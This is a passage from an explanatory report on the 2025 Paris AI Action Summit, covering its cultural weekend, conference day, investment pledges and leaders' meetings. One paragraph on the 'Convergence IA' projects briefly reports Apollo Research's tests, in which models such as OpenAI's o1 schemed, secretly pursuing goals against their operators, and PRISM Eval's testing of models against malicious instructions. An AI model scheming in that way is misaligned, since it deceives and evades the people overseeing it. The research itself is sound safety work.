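However, little time was left to change the draft declaration, which was dated 30 January, a week before the conference. According to the record of the Council of the European Union, the EU's member states completed their approval at 7.09 pm on 6 February, 49 minutes after the first day's closing discussion began in Palaiseau. Bengio, Allen, Brynjolfsson and Aghion were not due to speak until the following afternoon.

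## The public cultural weekend

After the sessions for researchers at the Palaiseau campus, the week continued in Paris with two days of events for the general public about AI and the arts, on Saturday 8 and Sunday 9 February. The Ministry of Culture organised them with support from the foreign ministry. Debates and workshops took place on the Saturday at the Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF), the national library, and an exhibition ran on both days at the Conciergerie, a medieval palace that later became a prison.

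According to Rachida Dati, the culture minister, the government had not originally planned the cultural weekend. She said at the opening that it was her initiative and that President Macron had agreed to it, as Gauvin reported for a photography magazine. He must have agreed by the end of 2024, because France included the weekend in its note to EU ministers that year.

The French Ministry of Culture was also responsible for coordinating the summit's cultural side with the envoy Roxanne Varza, so it could press its views on the organisers whether or not it held a weekend for the public.

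Everything was free. Visitors needed a reservation for the BnF but could walk into the Conciergerie without one, according to Le Bonbon's *AI in the Service of Art* (2025). Anyone could apply for a reservation, not only invited guests. The ministry first announced the exhibition for the Sunday only, then added the Saturday.

### Saturday at the national library

The day ran from 9.30 am until well after 8 pm and included seven round tables, counting the evening discussion on film. The Ministère de la Culture's *Le Week-end culturel de l'IA à la BnF* lists the speakers and times.

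Five of the six people on the opening panel were creators or represented them. The electronic musician Jean-Michel Jarre and the visual artist Justine Emard talked about their own work. Three others ran societies that manage authors' rights: Cécile Rap-Veber for composers and music publishers, Marie-Anne Ferry-Fall for visual artists, and Pascal Rogard for dramatists. The sixth panelist, Alexandra Bensamoun, was a legal scholar who was studying payment for authors at the request of a state advisory council on copyright.

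They mainly discussed the use of copyrighted works to train AI models, but they did not reject the technology. Jarre compared AI to a muse and was developing a system trained on his own music. Ferry-Fall said that 40% of authors had already tried generative AI, according to the Ministère de la Culture. The organisers arranged for two chatbots to answer the panel's questions on screens in the auditorium. This was a good demonstration, but none of the six speakers represented a company that builds large AI models, so nobody on stage was there to argue the developers' side.

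The BnF's reading list *Intelligence artificielle* (2025) had listed architecture and regional planning among the day's themes. The final programme included architecture under heritage. One example was Notre-Dame, where specialists built a digital copy of the cathedral, identified arch stones in photographs of the rubble, and virtually returned them to their original places. Visitors could also explore a 3D model of St Peter's Basilica, made by the French company Iconem with Microsoft and the Vatican.

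A French foreign ministry official moderated a session devoted to museums. Shah Faesal, of the Indian culture ministry, said that his country had 1,200 museums for 900 million internet users. Faesal, who was concerned with people who may never get to a museum, argued that AI could therefore make access to culture more equal. Marion Carré's start-up, Ask Mona, was working with OpenAI and the Palace of Versailles on a service that improves the visit for people already there by letting them talk to the garden's statues by phone.

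The session on genealogy covered Socface, a French project to transcribe every census from 1836 to 1936. Archives had already scanned the handwritten lists, and software now converts them into a database that the researchers expected to cover several hundred million individuals. Families can then search for their ancestors, and historians can study a century of population change without copying the records by hand.

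At 2 pm, the public broadcaster France Télévisions and CLEMI, the state centre for media education, held a session on generative AI and the news. Étienne Klein, a physicist and radio presenter, said that falsehood attracts people more than truth does, and called for more media education and for restoring trust in experts. Kak, a press cartoonist, had asked an AI system for an ordinary illustration and received one in under ten minutes, but it did much worse with a cartoon about current events. Afterwards, two people from France Télévisions led a workshop on the same subject, which the audience could join.

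The demonstrations elsewhere in the building were less demanding. Children aged six to ten made a card game about Greek heroes with generative AI. Adults could speak into an old telephone and see their words turned into a picture, or chat with imitations of Francis I and Marguerite Duras. At its stand, Universcience, the state science museums, used small robots to show teenagers how machines learn. The robots started with no learned behaviour, tried various actions, and came to choose some more often than others. The library, the national audiovisual institute INA and Inria presented Snoop, a search engine for large image and video collections, according to CENL's *The BnF and the artificial intelligence action summit* (2025).

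The culture ministry also showed Compar:IA, a tool it had developed because most language models are trained mainly on English text. Users ask different models the same question, compare the answers and vote for the one they prefer. The ministry collects the votes to help improve how future models handle French.

Meta supported one of the exhibits, *Deep Diving*, a film about the library's automated book-transport system that was made partly with Meta's Llama model. The association Cartooning for Peace showed press cartoons from around the world about the ethical, legal and political problems of AI.

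In the evening the cinema company MK2 screened prize-winning shorts from a festival that accepts only films made with generative AI at every stage. Raphaël Frydman, who won the festival's first edition, admitted that making images without a crew was "quite dizzying". Matthieu Lorrain of Google DeepMind expected such films to exist alongside conventional ones. The programme scheduled a discussion with the audience from 8.20 pm.

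### "Machina Sapiens" at the Conciergerie

The exhibition included about twenty works by French and foreign artists, arranged in three parts by its curator, Franck Bauchard. The Ministère de la Culture's *Le Week-end culturel de l'IA à la Conciergerie* describes the three parts.

"Log In!" was about the technology through which people encounter AI every day, such as face recognition, captchas (tests that websites use to keep out bots) and prompts. In Albertine Meunier's *Qui est là ?*, visitors typed a word on an old typewriter and a machine generated a picture of it. When one student typed "plane", the image appeared first as a negative and then cleared to show an aircraft from an airline that does not exist. Adam Harvey contributed a mirror with a warning that today's selfie is "tomorrow's biometric profile".

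The part called "Le Système IA" presented AI as the product of people, machines, infrastructure and data. A map of the AI industry by the Spanish collective Taller Estampa fitted this theme. It listed Google's water use in 2022 as nearly 20 billion litres, according to L'Œil de la Photographie's *“Machina Sapiens” the major ephemeral exhibition on AI*.

The last part drew on cybernetics and science fiction. In a video by Léa Collet, teenagers turned into flowers and a robotic voice told the viewer not to fear change. In a digital opera by Emilie Brout and Maxime Marion, a young man's avatar wept because the world had changed. On Sunday afternoon, Collet, the director Rocio Berenguer and Jarre each gave a masterclass.

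The ministry reported more than 14,000 visitors in its account of the exhibition and published no separate figure for the library. Even if the number covers both sites, the weekend drew more than three times as many people as the science conference.

It is harder to say how many of them were new to the subject. The student at the typewriter had written a master's dissertation on AI, and another visitor the ministry quoted was training to teach people about it. But the ministry also spoke to Pierre and Michèle, a couple aged 94 and 92. Pierre found the works admirable and a little incomprehensible, and wondered how much energy it took to make such images. Energy was also on the governments' agenda, but visitors could ask only an artist or a guide about it.

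### What the ministers did

Dati opened the weekend on Saturday morning and then toured the exhibits. The Ministère de la Culture announced in *Déplacement de Rachida Dati, ministre de la Culture, et Clara Chappaz* (2025) that she would visit the exhibition on Sunday with Chappaz, the minister for AI. The curator was to show them round with a group of INA students, and they were to meet the artists in front of accredited journalists. A closing reception at the ministry followed in the evening.

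None of the published schedules includes a session where a minister would take questions from the public. Dati may well have talked to visitors as she went round, but in the scheduled sessions the public could question only artists, film-makers and journalists.

In her speech, which the Ministère de la Culture published, she called AI an unprecedented opportunity for culture and said that this was the first international meeting on AI to treat culture as a subject in its own right. She set out her ministry's strategy, which includes support for innovation, fair payment for creators, training, action against disinformation and a smaller environmental footprint. She also wanted France's libraries and archives to supply training material so that AI models would cover French culture. The BnF, where she was speaking, was already working with INA on such a project.

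### Whether any of it could reach the governments' text

The weekend came too late to shape the declaration. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments received a version of the text on Friday 7 February. That version already mentioned linguistic diversity, intellectual property rights and the risks of AI to "information integrity", the points closest to Saturday's debates, but it did not mention culture by name.

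The ministry also did not appoint a rapporteur or promise the delegations a report on what the public thought. The only visitors' opinions it planned to collect and use were the votes in Compar:IA, which were about the quality of chatbots' answers rather than policy.

Dati pointed instead to a round table on culture at the Grand Palais on Monday, where heads of state, technology companies and artists would meet. But the organisers had already dropped a planned charter on copyright, the most concrete thing the cultural sector had hoped for, Szczepanski (2025) reported in *Culture at the IA summit* four days before the weekend. One of Macron's advisers considered the subject too "Franco-French". Dati seems to have been replying when she insisted on Saturday that copyright was not a "Franco-French debate". If so, she was continuing in public an argument that her ministry had lost inside the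 government.

On 7 February, just before the weekend, 38 international organisations from the creative industries published a joint appeal for AI development that respects copyright, according to UPFI's *Sommet de l'IA* (2025). Pillaudin (2025) reported in *Sommet IA* that some journalists, writers and performers also took part in a counter-summit near the Grand Palais the following Monday.

### What followed

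The weekend's main political announcement was a national consultation on a market for cultural data that would respect copyright. Dati announced it with Chappaz's backing in her opening speech, before the first panel.

The two ministers formally launched the consultation in April 2025 and, in the Ministère de la Culture's *Lancement d'une concertation entre les développeurs de modèles d'IA générative*, described it as a continuation of the summit's dialogue. The talks opened in June under the economist Marc Bourreau and Maxime Boutron, a member of France's highest administrative court. The ministries selected the participants, who were AI developers and representatives of rights holders. They were to discuss licences, forms of payment and better ways for authors to refuse the use of their work. Their remit excluded matters under negotiation at European level, such as how far trade secrets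 limit a developer's duty of transparency, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Lancement de la concertation entre les développeurs de modèles d'IA générative*.

After five plenary meetings and forty bilateral ones, the Ministère de la Culture concluded that the two sides understood each other better but that the few existing licensing agreements did not ensure fair payment. It said the state could legitimately consider legislation. One option was to presume that an AI company had used a cultural work, leaving the company to prove that it had not.

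In April 2026 the BnF hosted NOÛS, an eleven-day festival on art and AI that was a successor of sorts to the public side of the weekend. CENL's *NOÛS Festival to Explore Artistic Creation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced it. The festival's organisers, the library's subsidiary BnF-Partenariats and the production group Fisheye, were also the partners behind *Deep Diving*.

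## The conference day at the Grand Palais on 10 February

On Monday 10 February the summit week moved to the Grand Palais, a glass-domed exhibition hall, and guests now needed an invitation. Bouverot had told Maddyness that the summit would be "a mix of VivaTech, Choose France, and a diplomatic event". VivaTech is a technology fair in Paris, and Choose France is the yearly meeting where the president courts foreign investors. Monday was mainly about technology and investment, though the conference programme also included unions, economists and critics of the industry. Most of the diplomacy took place on Tuesday.

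### The order of the day

The running order, which Maddyness (2025) published that morning, began with Bouverot and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Discussions would follow in several parts of the building at once, on subjects including work, cyberattacks, misinformation and the risks of AI. Four people would give demonstrations at the end of the afternoon:

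- Patrick Pérez of the French research lab Kyutai, which had just released a model for simultaneous translation
- Sundar Pichai, the head of Google
- John Elkann, the chairman of the carmaker Stellantis
- Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral

Macron would then close the day at 5.30 pm.

The day seems to have kept fairly close to this plan. The News International's *World and tech leaders grapple with AI challenges at Paris summit* reports that Bouverot opened the summit by saying that AI aroused "immense hopes and, at times, exaggerated fear". She also told the guests that the technology's present course was environmentally unsustainable. Pichai said in his speech that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Mensch came on soon afterwards and called for faster adoption, in an interview with a journalist rather than a speech, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at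 Paris' AI summit*. Macron spoke last, before the presentation of a work of art by the musician Agoria. Li, Pérez and Elkann were on the programme, but that shows only that the organisers planned for them to appear.

Elkann and Mensch had a reason to appear one after the other, since Peugeot and Citroën, both Stellantis brands, had finalised an agreement with Mistral that day. Macron (2025) announced the agreement in his closing speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*.

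The AI Action Summit press kit had promised an opportunity to take stock of the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had already made, but this apparently came to little. Although many of the companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, none presented its framework at the event, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. They used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products. Officials from about a hundred countries were due in Paris, so the companies missed an unusually good chance to explain how they would decide that a model was too dangerous.

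### Invitations and attendance

The rule for inviting companies and civil society groups "on an inclusive basis" required them to be committed to the summit's aims and to want to contribute actively to the debate. Both conditions are harder to check than the rule for companies at Bletchley Park, which depended on whether a firm built frontier models.

France wanted a much wider range of businesses. In the press kit, it spoke of inviting participants from the whole "value chain", from infrastructure to finished applications, to demonstrate their technology and describe its difficulties. Chappaz said that "selected French companies" would meet researchers, heads of state and other decision-makers on the Monday, and named Mistral, the health insurer Alan and the business software company Pigment. Inviting such companies was also a way to promote French exports.

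The test of commitment did not keep out critics. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West came as delegates. They run the AI Now Institute, an American research group that opposes the concentration of power in large technology firms. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they warned that "the false urgency of the global AI arms race" was about to overwhelm the summit's public-interest aims.

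The published attendance figures range from just under 1,000 to about 1,500, partly because they cover different groups.

| Figure | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000, besides delegations from almost 100 countries | Companies and civil society over both days, as expected beforehand | AI Action Summit |
| About 1,000 | Participants expected on 10 February | Maddyness |
| Almost 1,000 | Business, government and civil society on 10 February | AI for Good |
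| Around 1,500 | Guests on 10 February | The News International |
| Over 1,000, from more than 100 countries | Participants in the whole summit, including heads of state | CSIS |

The organisers' figure leaves out government delegations. They repeated it on the opening day, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Adding five people from each of about a hundred countries would bring the total to roughly 1,500, which may explain the highest estimate. But the figures do not fully agree, because AI for Good counted fewer than 1,000 people with government included. By any of these counts, the forum day was about seven to ten times the size of the Bletchley Park meeting and well under half the size of the science conference in Palaiseau.

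The guests included political leaders, heads of international organisations, executives from American, European and Asian companies, researchers, artists and union leaders. Maricarmen Sequera, who directs the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, attended and considered the summit one of the most relevant events of her career. But TEDIC complained that the panels on human rights were few, shallow and dominated by large technology companies. It also found the African Union well represented but Latin America largely absent, despite delegations from Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica.

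TEDIC quoted two other groups with similar objections. Derechos Digitales, which works on digital rights in Latin America, observed that most representatives came from Europe and North America. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, regretted that the summit had paid too little attention to people AI systems had already harmed.

Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance was more satisfied. He said in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) that the organisers had "certainly made sure to include the Majority World at the table", meaning the countries outside the rich West. These judgements can be reconciled. India co-chaired the summit and many governments from Africa and Asia took part, but a government delegation does not necessarily speak for its country's campaigners and workers. A small organisation in Asunción also has to find the money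 to travel to Paris.

### How the sessions came together

Outside organisations prepared some of the programme and brought their own speakers. One was Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers around the world. It planned an afternoon of discussions inside the summit, with a live broadcast for anyone who registered. The journalist Jo Coburn was to moderate.

The agenda put people with different interests on the same panels. Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's effect on the climate at the software company Hugging Face, was to join Patrick Pouyanné, the head of the oil company TotalEnergies, in the session on sustainability. A panel on competition included the economist Mariana Mazzucato and the investor Reid Hoffman. The programme was to end with a conversation between Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Barrot, the French foreign minister.

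The line-up was still changing before the event. Project Syndicate's version of the speaker list included the head of the Indian technology company Infosys, who is not on the timed agenda.

Speakers had little time. The two largest panels each had 40 minutes for four people, including questions from journalists, so each person had less than ten minutes. Petr Pavel, the Czech president, and Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, each had a five-minute slot, which was enough to state a position but too short for anyone to test it.

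The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable general-purpose models, coordinated two sessions. The first was a panel with an update on the EU's code of practice, which is meant to help developers of such models comply with the AI Act. The second was a workshop on "AI factories", centres that give start-ups and researchers access to European supercomputers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was due to speak at both, according to its press release of 7 February 2025. Guests could learn about the Commission's plans and perhaps press for changes, but decisions about them were made in Brussels.

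#### The "Convergence IA" challenges

France's investment office devoted part of the day to the results of 35 projects it called the "Convergence IA" challenges. It launched the challenges in November 2024. More than 100 teams applied within four working days, and a jury from several ministries chose the 35, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2025). More than a third of the projects had leaders outside France. The teams presented their work at stands, in round tables and in short pitches.

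The subjects ranged from farming and medicine to the safety of AI models. Hugging Face, Meta and others showed AI Energy Score, which compares the energy use of more than 200 models. CivicDataLab, an Indian group, had built a tool that helps officials direct flood relief to the districts most at risk. The organisers reported that 95% of the funding in the state of Assam went to the most vulnerable districts. The national library, INA and Inria also had a project for searching historical images, apparently a version of the search engine that visitors had tried on Saturday.

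Two of the projects dealt directly with the frontier risks discussed at Bletchley Park. The French company PRISM Eval tested how well 25 language models withstood malicious instructions, using a measure based on how long an attack takes to succeed. Apollo Research reported six tests of "scheming", in which a model secretly works towards a goal against the wishes of the people who run it. Some leading models, notably OpenAI's o1, reasoned this way when the researchers gave them a goal and placed them in a situation that encouraged it. Other projects at the Grand Palais included firefighting robots and software that reads old musical scores.

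The word "results" overstated what some of the challenges had produced. The government marked at least seven of the 35 as still starting or yet to start, including one on brain tumours and another on measuring carbon in farmland. Others presented work much older than two months. The trustworthy-AI programme Confiance.ai had been running for four years, and CivicDataLab's tool was already in use in several Indian states. It was unreasonable to expect much finished research between November and February. The challenges were more successful as a way to find 35 projects to show, and the open competition gave lesser-known teams a chance to take part.

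#### The sessions on work

Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, warned delegates that AI could become "yet another engine of inequality", Big Issue reported. She thought this would happen if workers had no say in how employers used the technology and shared the gains. In remarks prepared for a talk that day, she said even modest projections implied the displacement of many millions of workers over the following five years.

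Gilbert Houngbo, who heads the International Labour Organization (the UN agency for work), said that on the available evidence AI was creating more jobs than it destroyed, according to The Jordan Times' *Labour impact and trade windfall on agenda at Paris AI summit*. But it was mostly replacing clerical work, which women do more often than men, so it could widen the gender pay gap. The new jobs might also pay less and offer weaker protection.

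Hoffman's and Houngbo's statements are compatible, because an economy can gain jobs overall while millions of people lose theirs, particularly if the new jobs are in other places or need other skills. They were probably describing the same change, with Hoffman focusing on the people who would have to move.

As on the science days, the unions could speak but had no part in the negotiations. Hoffman could at least put her case to executives and officials who might never attend a union conference.

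The head of the World Trade Organization, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argued for wide adoption of AI. Her staff had calculated that if almost everyone used it, trade could grow by up to 14 percentage points more than on its current trend. But if countries adopted conflicting rules on AI and data, trade and output could shrink. This was an argument for international agreement on regulation, although new regulations were not on the summit's agenda, according to Table.Media's *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

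### Announcements and private meetings

Several groups timed announcements for the start of the summit. More than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral, launched an initiative on Monday to increase the use of AI in industry. OpenAI, the gaming platform Roblox and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt announced free tools against online harms such as images of child sexual abuse. On Sunday, governments, companies and foundations had promised $400 million to Current AI, a partnership to develop AI in the public interest. All of these groups had formed before the guests arrived. The summit gave them an audience, press attention and a deadline that probably helped the partners finish negotiating.

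The organisers also expected many bilateral meetings between people who had never come together in this way. Rebecca Finlay, head of Partnership on AI, thought these contacts were the main benefit. She told Axios that the right people had come and were having the right conversations about safety and responsibility, even if the official results brought no tangible progress. Her view is hard to check because such conversations leave few records.

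OpenAI's executives gave a different account of the private meetings, saying that government leaders were more interested in getting large data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. Leaders had good reason to raise that subject with OpenAI in particular, because it was leading Stargate, a $500 billion American plan to build data centres. Still, Kak and Myers West, who were critics of the company, also concluded that the important bargaining was about investment. They wrote that industry and the governments courting it were setting the terms of the AI race in closed conversations outside the summit.

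The organisers described Monday's forum as a day of conferences, round tables and presentations, "focused largely on solutions", and reserved the discussion of common action for the leaders on Tuesday. The panels had moderators and time limits, but no draft to amend and no delegates with a mandate to negotiate, so it would be unfair to count the lack of an agreement that day as a failure of the negotiation.

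### Macron's closing speech and the €109 billion

Macron began in French by praising progress and promising to keep protecting copyright, human creativity and children. This at least acknowledged the cause of the rights holders who had lost their planned charter. He then switched to English for a long appeal to investors. He called the summit a collective "Choose for AI", an echo of Choose France, and told the guests why they should choose Europe and France, which he said was "exactly what this summit is about".

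His main evidence was €109 billion of private investment in French AI. He had announced the figure on television on Sunday evening, and on Monday he said investors would confirm it during the summit. It included €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a giant data centre, and €20 billion from the Canadian investment company Brookfield for other data centres. These two promises made up 46% to 64% of the total.

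Macron compared the sum with Stargate and said it was on the same scale relative to the size of each country. The comparison holds by population, since the American plan was worth a little over four times as much and the United States has about five times as many people. But both figures were promises, and companies can postpone or shrink data centres long after a president announces them.

France's best argument was its electricity supply. Macron said that nuclear power stations produce more than 75% of it and that the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. Playing on Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill", he said that in France one could simply "plug, baby, plug". Averaged over a year, 90 terawatt-hours is a little more than 10 gigawatts, enough for about ten very large data centres that each draw one gigawatt continuously. This average somewhat overstates the power available,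 since data centres also need electricity on cold winter evenings, when French households use much more for heating. Macron also offered 35 sites the government had already identified, and a plan to raise the number of data and AI specialists trained each year from 40,000 to 100,000.

Macron urged European companies to buy European AI, because he thought American, Chinese and Indian companies already favoured products from their own countries. He was also careful to reassure the Americans and Asians in the audience. He needed to, because nearly half, and possibly more, of the €109 billion to be invested in AI in France was to come from outside Europe.

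Macron mentioned very little from the day's discussions. He referred to a remark that morning about human creativity, and he answered only one message from the guests with a policy. Investors had told him again that Europe was too slow, so he promised them a "Notre-Dame de Paris strategy", named after the cathedral that France restored in five years after a fire in 2019. The government would set a deadline, simplify procedures and put one person in charge.

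Even this was partly an existing policy. The organisers' press kit, written before the summit, already described a bill to speed up planning permission and grid connections for data centres. The investors therefore did not give Macron the idea on Monday, though they may have strengthened his resolve.

He told the guests that the leaders would discuss the public interest and what he called "smart regulation" the next day. On Monday he treated rules mainly as a cause of delay, and promised to simplify European rules and bring them into line with the rest of the world. When he described the European model of AI, he chose intellectual property, creativity and the protection of the young, which were unlikely to worry investors much. CSIS noted that he left out safety and fundamental rights, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020.

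CSIS judged that the summit's large number of participants helped France attract interest and investment in its AI sector. It is harder to tell how much of the €109 billion depended on the event. Investors negotiate projects of this size over many months, and some would surely have built in France anyway because of its electricity. The summit gave them a date to announce their plans and allowed Macron to present those plans as a single figure.

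It is also difficult to hold anyone to that number. Macron spoke only of "the years to come" and gave no deadline for spending the money. The lower and upper ends of the Emirati pledge were €20 billion apart, about eight times the roughly €2.5 billion the French state had put into its AI strategy since 2018. Without a timetable, neither a slow start nor the opening of one data centre would show whether the investors had kept their promise.

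## The leaders' meetings at the Élysée and the Grand Palais

The organisers had reserved discussion of common action for the leaders' plenary on Tuesday 11 February. Before that, governments were due to meet in three smaller groups: the Global Partnership on AI on Sunday, European leaders with company heads on Monday, and the guests at President Macron's dinner on Monday evening. Negotiation was most likely to happen in these smaller meetings, but there is very little record of them.

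### The Global Partnership on AI

Of the three small meetings, the partnership's session on 9 February had the clearest task, which was to agree on an action plan for 2025 with Barrot, the French foreign minister. The AI Action Summit press kit explains that France wanted the meeting because the organisers did not believe that one body could govern AI. They preferred to coordinate existing initiatives, and gave the partnership as an example.

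The session was to take place "in an expanded format", which presumably means that governments or organisations from outside the partnership could attend. The press kit does not name them. Neither a list of participants nor the finished plan seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the meeting achieved its purpose.

Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, brought up the partnership again at the end of Tuesday's plenary. Although the members had widened it on Sunday, he evidently thought they should go further. He asked the other leaders to make it "truly global in nature" and more open to the needs of the Global South (Modi, 2025, *PM Modi’s Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*).

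### European leaders and chief executives

On Monday 10 February, Macron received European heads of state and government and the heads of European companies at the Élysée. The European Commission had announced that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, would attend with two executive vice-presidents. AFP's *European leaders meet in Paris on sidelines of AI Action Summit* shows her joining the other leaders there.

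The only public text from the meeting seems to be *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*. Von der Leyen thanked Macron for the chance "to coordinate among us, Europeans" and named Mistral and the defence company Helsing among the firms present. Her subject was computing power. The EU had set up twelve AI factories, its shared supercomputing centres, and seven were running. She now wanted "gigafactories", much larger centres for training very large models.

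Von der Leyen compared these centres to CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, where scientists from many countries share equipment that none of them could afford alone. CERN does not depend on private investors, but she said the gigafactories would need companies as full partners and more capital, which the leaders would discuss "tomorrow".

At the plenary the next day she launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. It added €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged, and included a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Given the size of these sums, the Commission and the companies had probably done most of the work before they came to the Élysée, which would make Monday's meeting more about coordination than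 bargaining. What the executives wanted in return is not public.

Some executives also had private access to leaders. Von der Leyen was due to meet Christophe Fouquet, the head of ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing advanced chips, according to the European Commission's *Calendrier du lundi 10 février 2025 au dimanche 16 février 2025* (2025). A Reuters caption in Deccan Herald's *PM Modi greeted by 'friend' President Macron in Paris* (2025) mentions a meeting with international AI investors at the Élysée on the same day. The caption may refer to a separate meeting or to that evening's dinner.

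### The dinner

The Embassy of India in Paris (2025) lists the dinner guests as heads of state and government, leaders of international organisations and chief executives of major AI companies. Firstpost names Sundar Pichai of Google, the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau, the German chancellor Olaf Scholz, Modi and the American vice-president JD Vance. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also attended, according to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in France, 10-12 February*.

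Sanger (2025) called it an "informal working dinner" in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 10, 2025*. Sanger, a New York Times journalist, was writing for the press pool, a small group of reporters who follow an official and share their notes with other reporters. The pool could report that Vance's motorcade arrived at 8.26 pm and that he went inside, but nothing about the conversation.

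The organisers seem to have published no agenda, statement or summary for the dinner. The next day, reporters heard Modi call it "a very good get together" and Vance agree that it had been very nice. Vance had said that he was attending the summit mainly to talk privately with other leaders about ending the war in Ukraine (Corbet, Madhani and Adamson, 2025, *JD Vance says the main reason he’s attending the global AI summit*).

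The private meeting in Paris brought together a group of leaders and AI executives similar to the one at Rishi Sunak's small session at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley session ended with a published statement on testing AI models, but as far as the public record shows, participants in the Paris meeting had no proposal to decide on.

### The plenary at the Grand Palais

The Tuesday morning session left little time for discussion. Maddyness had written beforehand that the fate of the summit would be decided then, which was a natural reading of the programme.

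The press kit had promised high-level guests from companies, civil society and international organisations alongside the heads of state and government, and von der Leyen directly addressed the entrepreneurs, researchers and investors in the audience. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that leaders or other senior representatives from more than 30 countries joined the group photograph afterwards. A minister who wanted to question another government's position would have had to do so in front of business leaders, campaigners and the press.

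According to Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, Macron spoke briefly, then Modi spoke at much greater length. Vance followed at 10.50 am, with reporters free to watch. Von der Leyen spoke next, according to CSIS. Guterres also spoke that morning, and the session ended with remarks from Modi and a speech by Macron, whom News4JAX (2025) shows at the podium.

Judging by the published times, the plenary lasted three hours at most, and probably less. Vance entered the building a little before 10 am and talked to people outside the hall before Macron began. Modi's website posted his closing remarks at 5.35 pm Indian time (1.05 pm in Paris). Three minutes later, Vance's car arrived at the Élysée, where Macron was waiting to greet him.

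Von der Leyen spoke for almost twelve minutes, according to the European Commission's audiovisual service (2025), whose recording of the speeches runs for an hour and eight minutes. Three hours would have been enough for fifteen twelve-minute speeches, or for thirty delegations to speak for six minutes each.

Some of the morning may have gone to other things, since captions in News4JAX place the musician Pharrell Williams on a panel at the Grand Palais that day. The Indian embassy wrote that the summit "featured discussions" on access to infrastructure, public interest AI, sustainability and safe governance, but it did not say who took part, who disagreed or whether anyone changed position. These subjects are so close to the summit's official themes that the embassy could have written the list beforehand. There is no public transcript of an exchange between leaders.

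#### What the leaders said

According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY*, Macron drew three messages from the summit: it was time for innovation and rapid acceleration, the world had to build trust, and international governance was important.

According to the text on PMIndia, his office's website, Modi called for common standards that would address risks and build trust. He argued that governance also means giving everyone access to AI, since the Global South has the least computing power, talent, data and money.

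Vance said that the United States planned to dominate AI, from chips to language models, and would not let excessive regulation hold it back. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which he said forced American companies into censorship, and its General Data Protection Regulation, which he thought was so complex that it discouraged small firms from selling in Europe.

Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice-premier and President Xi Jinping's special representative, said China was willing to work with other countries on developing AI, keeping it secure and sharing its achievements. He presented Xi's 2023 Global Initiative for AI Governance as China's contribution to the rules.

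Von der Leyen denied that Europe had already lost the AI race to the United States and China. She argued in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that Europe could lead by using AI in industry, with one set of safety rules instead of 27 and less red tape.

Zhang may not have spoken at the plenary. Xinhua and Newsgd (2025), both Chinese outlets, date his speech to Monday, although Newsgd places the summit's "formal talks" on Tuesday. Zhang was in Tuesday's group photograph. If the Monday date is correct, he spoke before Vance warned against working with authoritarian governments that use AI for censorship and surveillance. Vance did not name China, and there is no report of a Chinese reply from the floor.

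The other speakers largely did not respond to one another either. Modi asked for common international rules, and Vance, who had just listened to him, rejected heavy regulation without addressing safeguards. Von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, but she was reading a prepared text, so this was probably not a concession to Vance. Guterres warned that a few companies and countries were racing ahead while most developing nations were "left out in the cold", and he offered the UN as the place to coordinate rules. No other speaker is known to have said whether they accepted the offer.

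#### Vance's departure

Vance left before von der Leyen spoke. CSIS saw this as a clear symbol of how far apart the EU and the United States were on AI policy, but also found it odd, because von der Leyen, too, talked about action and optimism.

Neither CSIS nor Sanger explains why Vance left. Sanger reported at 11.16 that the press pool was moving to the Élysée, but Vance did not arrive there for lunch until 1.08 pm, so a tight schedule is not an obvious explanation. He may have had no interest in a speech his staff could read. He was not there to answer von der Leyen, and any discussion the leaders held later that morning was probably without the head of the American delegation.

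Vance met von der Leyen privately that afternoon. She praised the optimism in his speech, and Sanger noted that she did not mention their disagreement over strategy. She had issued a harsh statement the same day on American steel tariffs, a more urgent dispute with Washington than AI.

### India as co-chair

India had helped prepare the summit as a member of the steering committee and all five contact groups, and it co-chaired the group on global governance. During the leaders' meetings, its role consisted mainly of Modi's two speeches. Macron invited him to give the opening address, which put the concerns of developing countries before those of the United States and the EU. This was a change from Bletchley Park, where the British had run the meeting alone.

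Modi also used his address to promote India's digital public services, which cover more than 1.4 billion people at very low cost, and its scheme for giving start-ups and researchers affordable computing power. He offered to share this experience with others. For a government without its own data centres, this offer was more practical than most of the plenary remarks about trust and cooperation.

In his closing remarks he said that the discussions had shown "unity in vision and unity in purpose across stakeholders". This was more polite than accurate, since Vance had spent part of the morning attacking European regulation, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration. He also congratulated France on two new initiatives, an "AI Foundation" and a "Council for Sustainable AI", and promised India's support. Since he was congratulating his co-chair on the results, he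 was probably not their main author.

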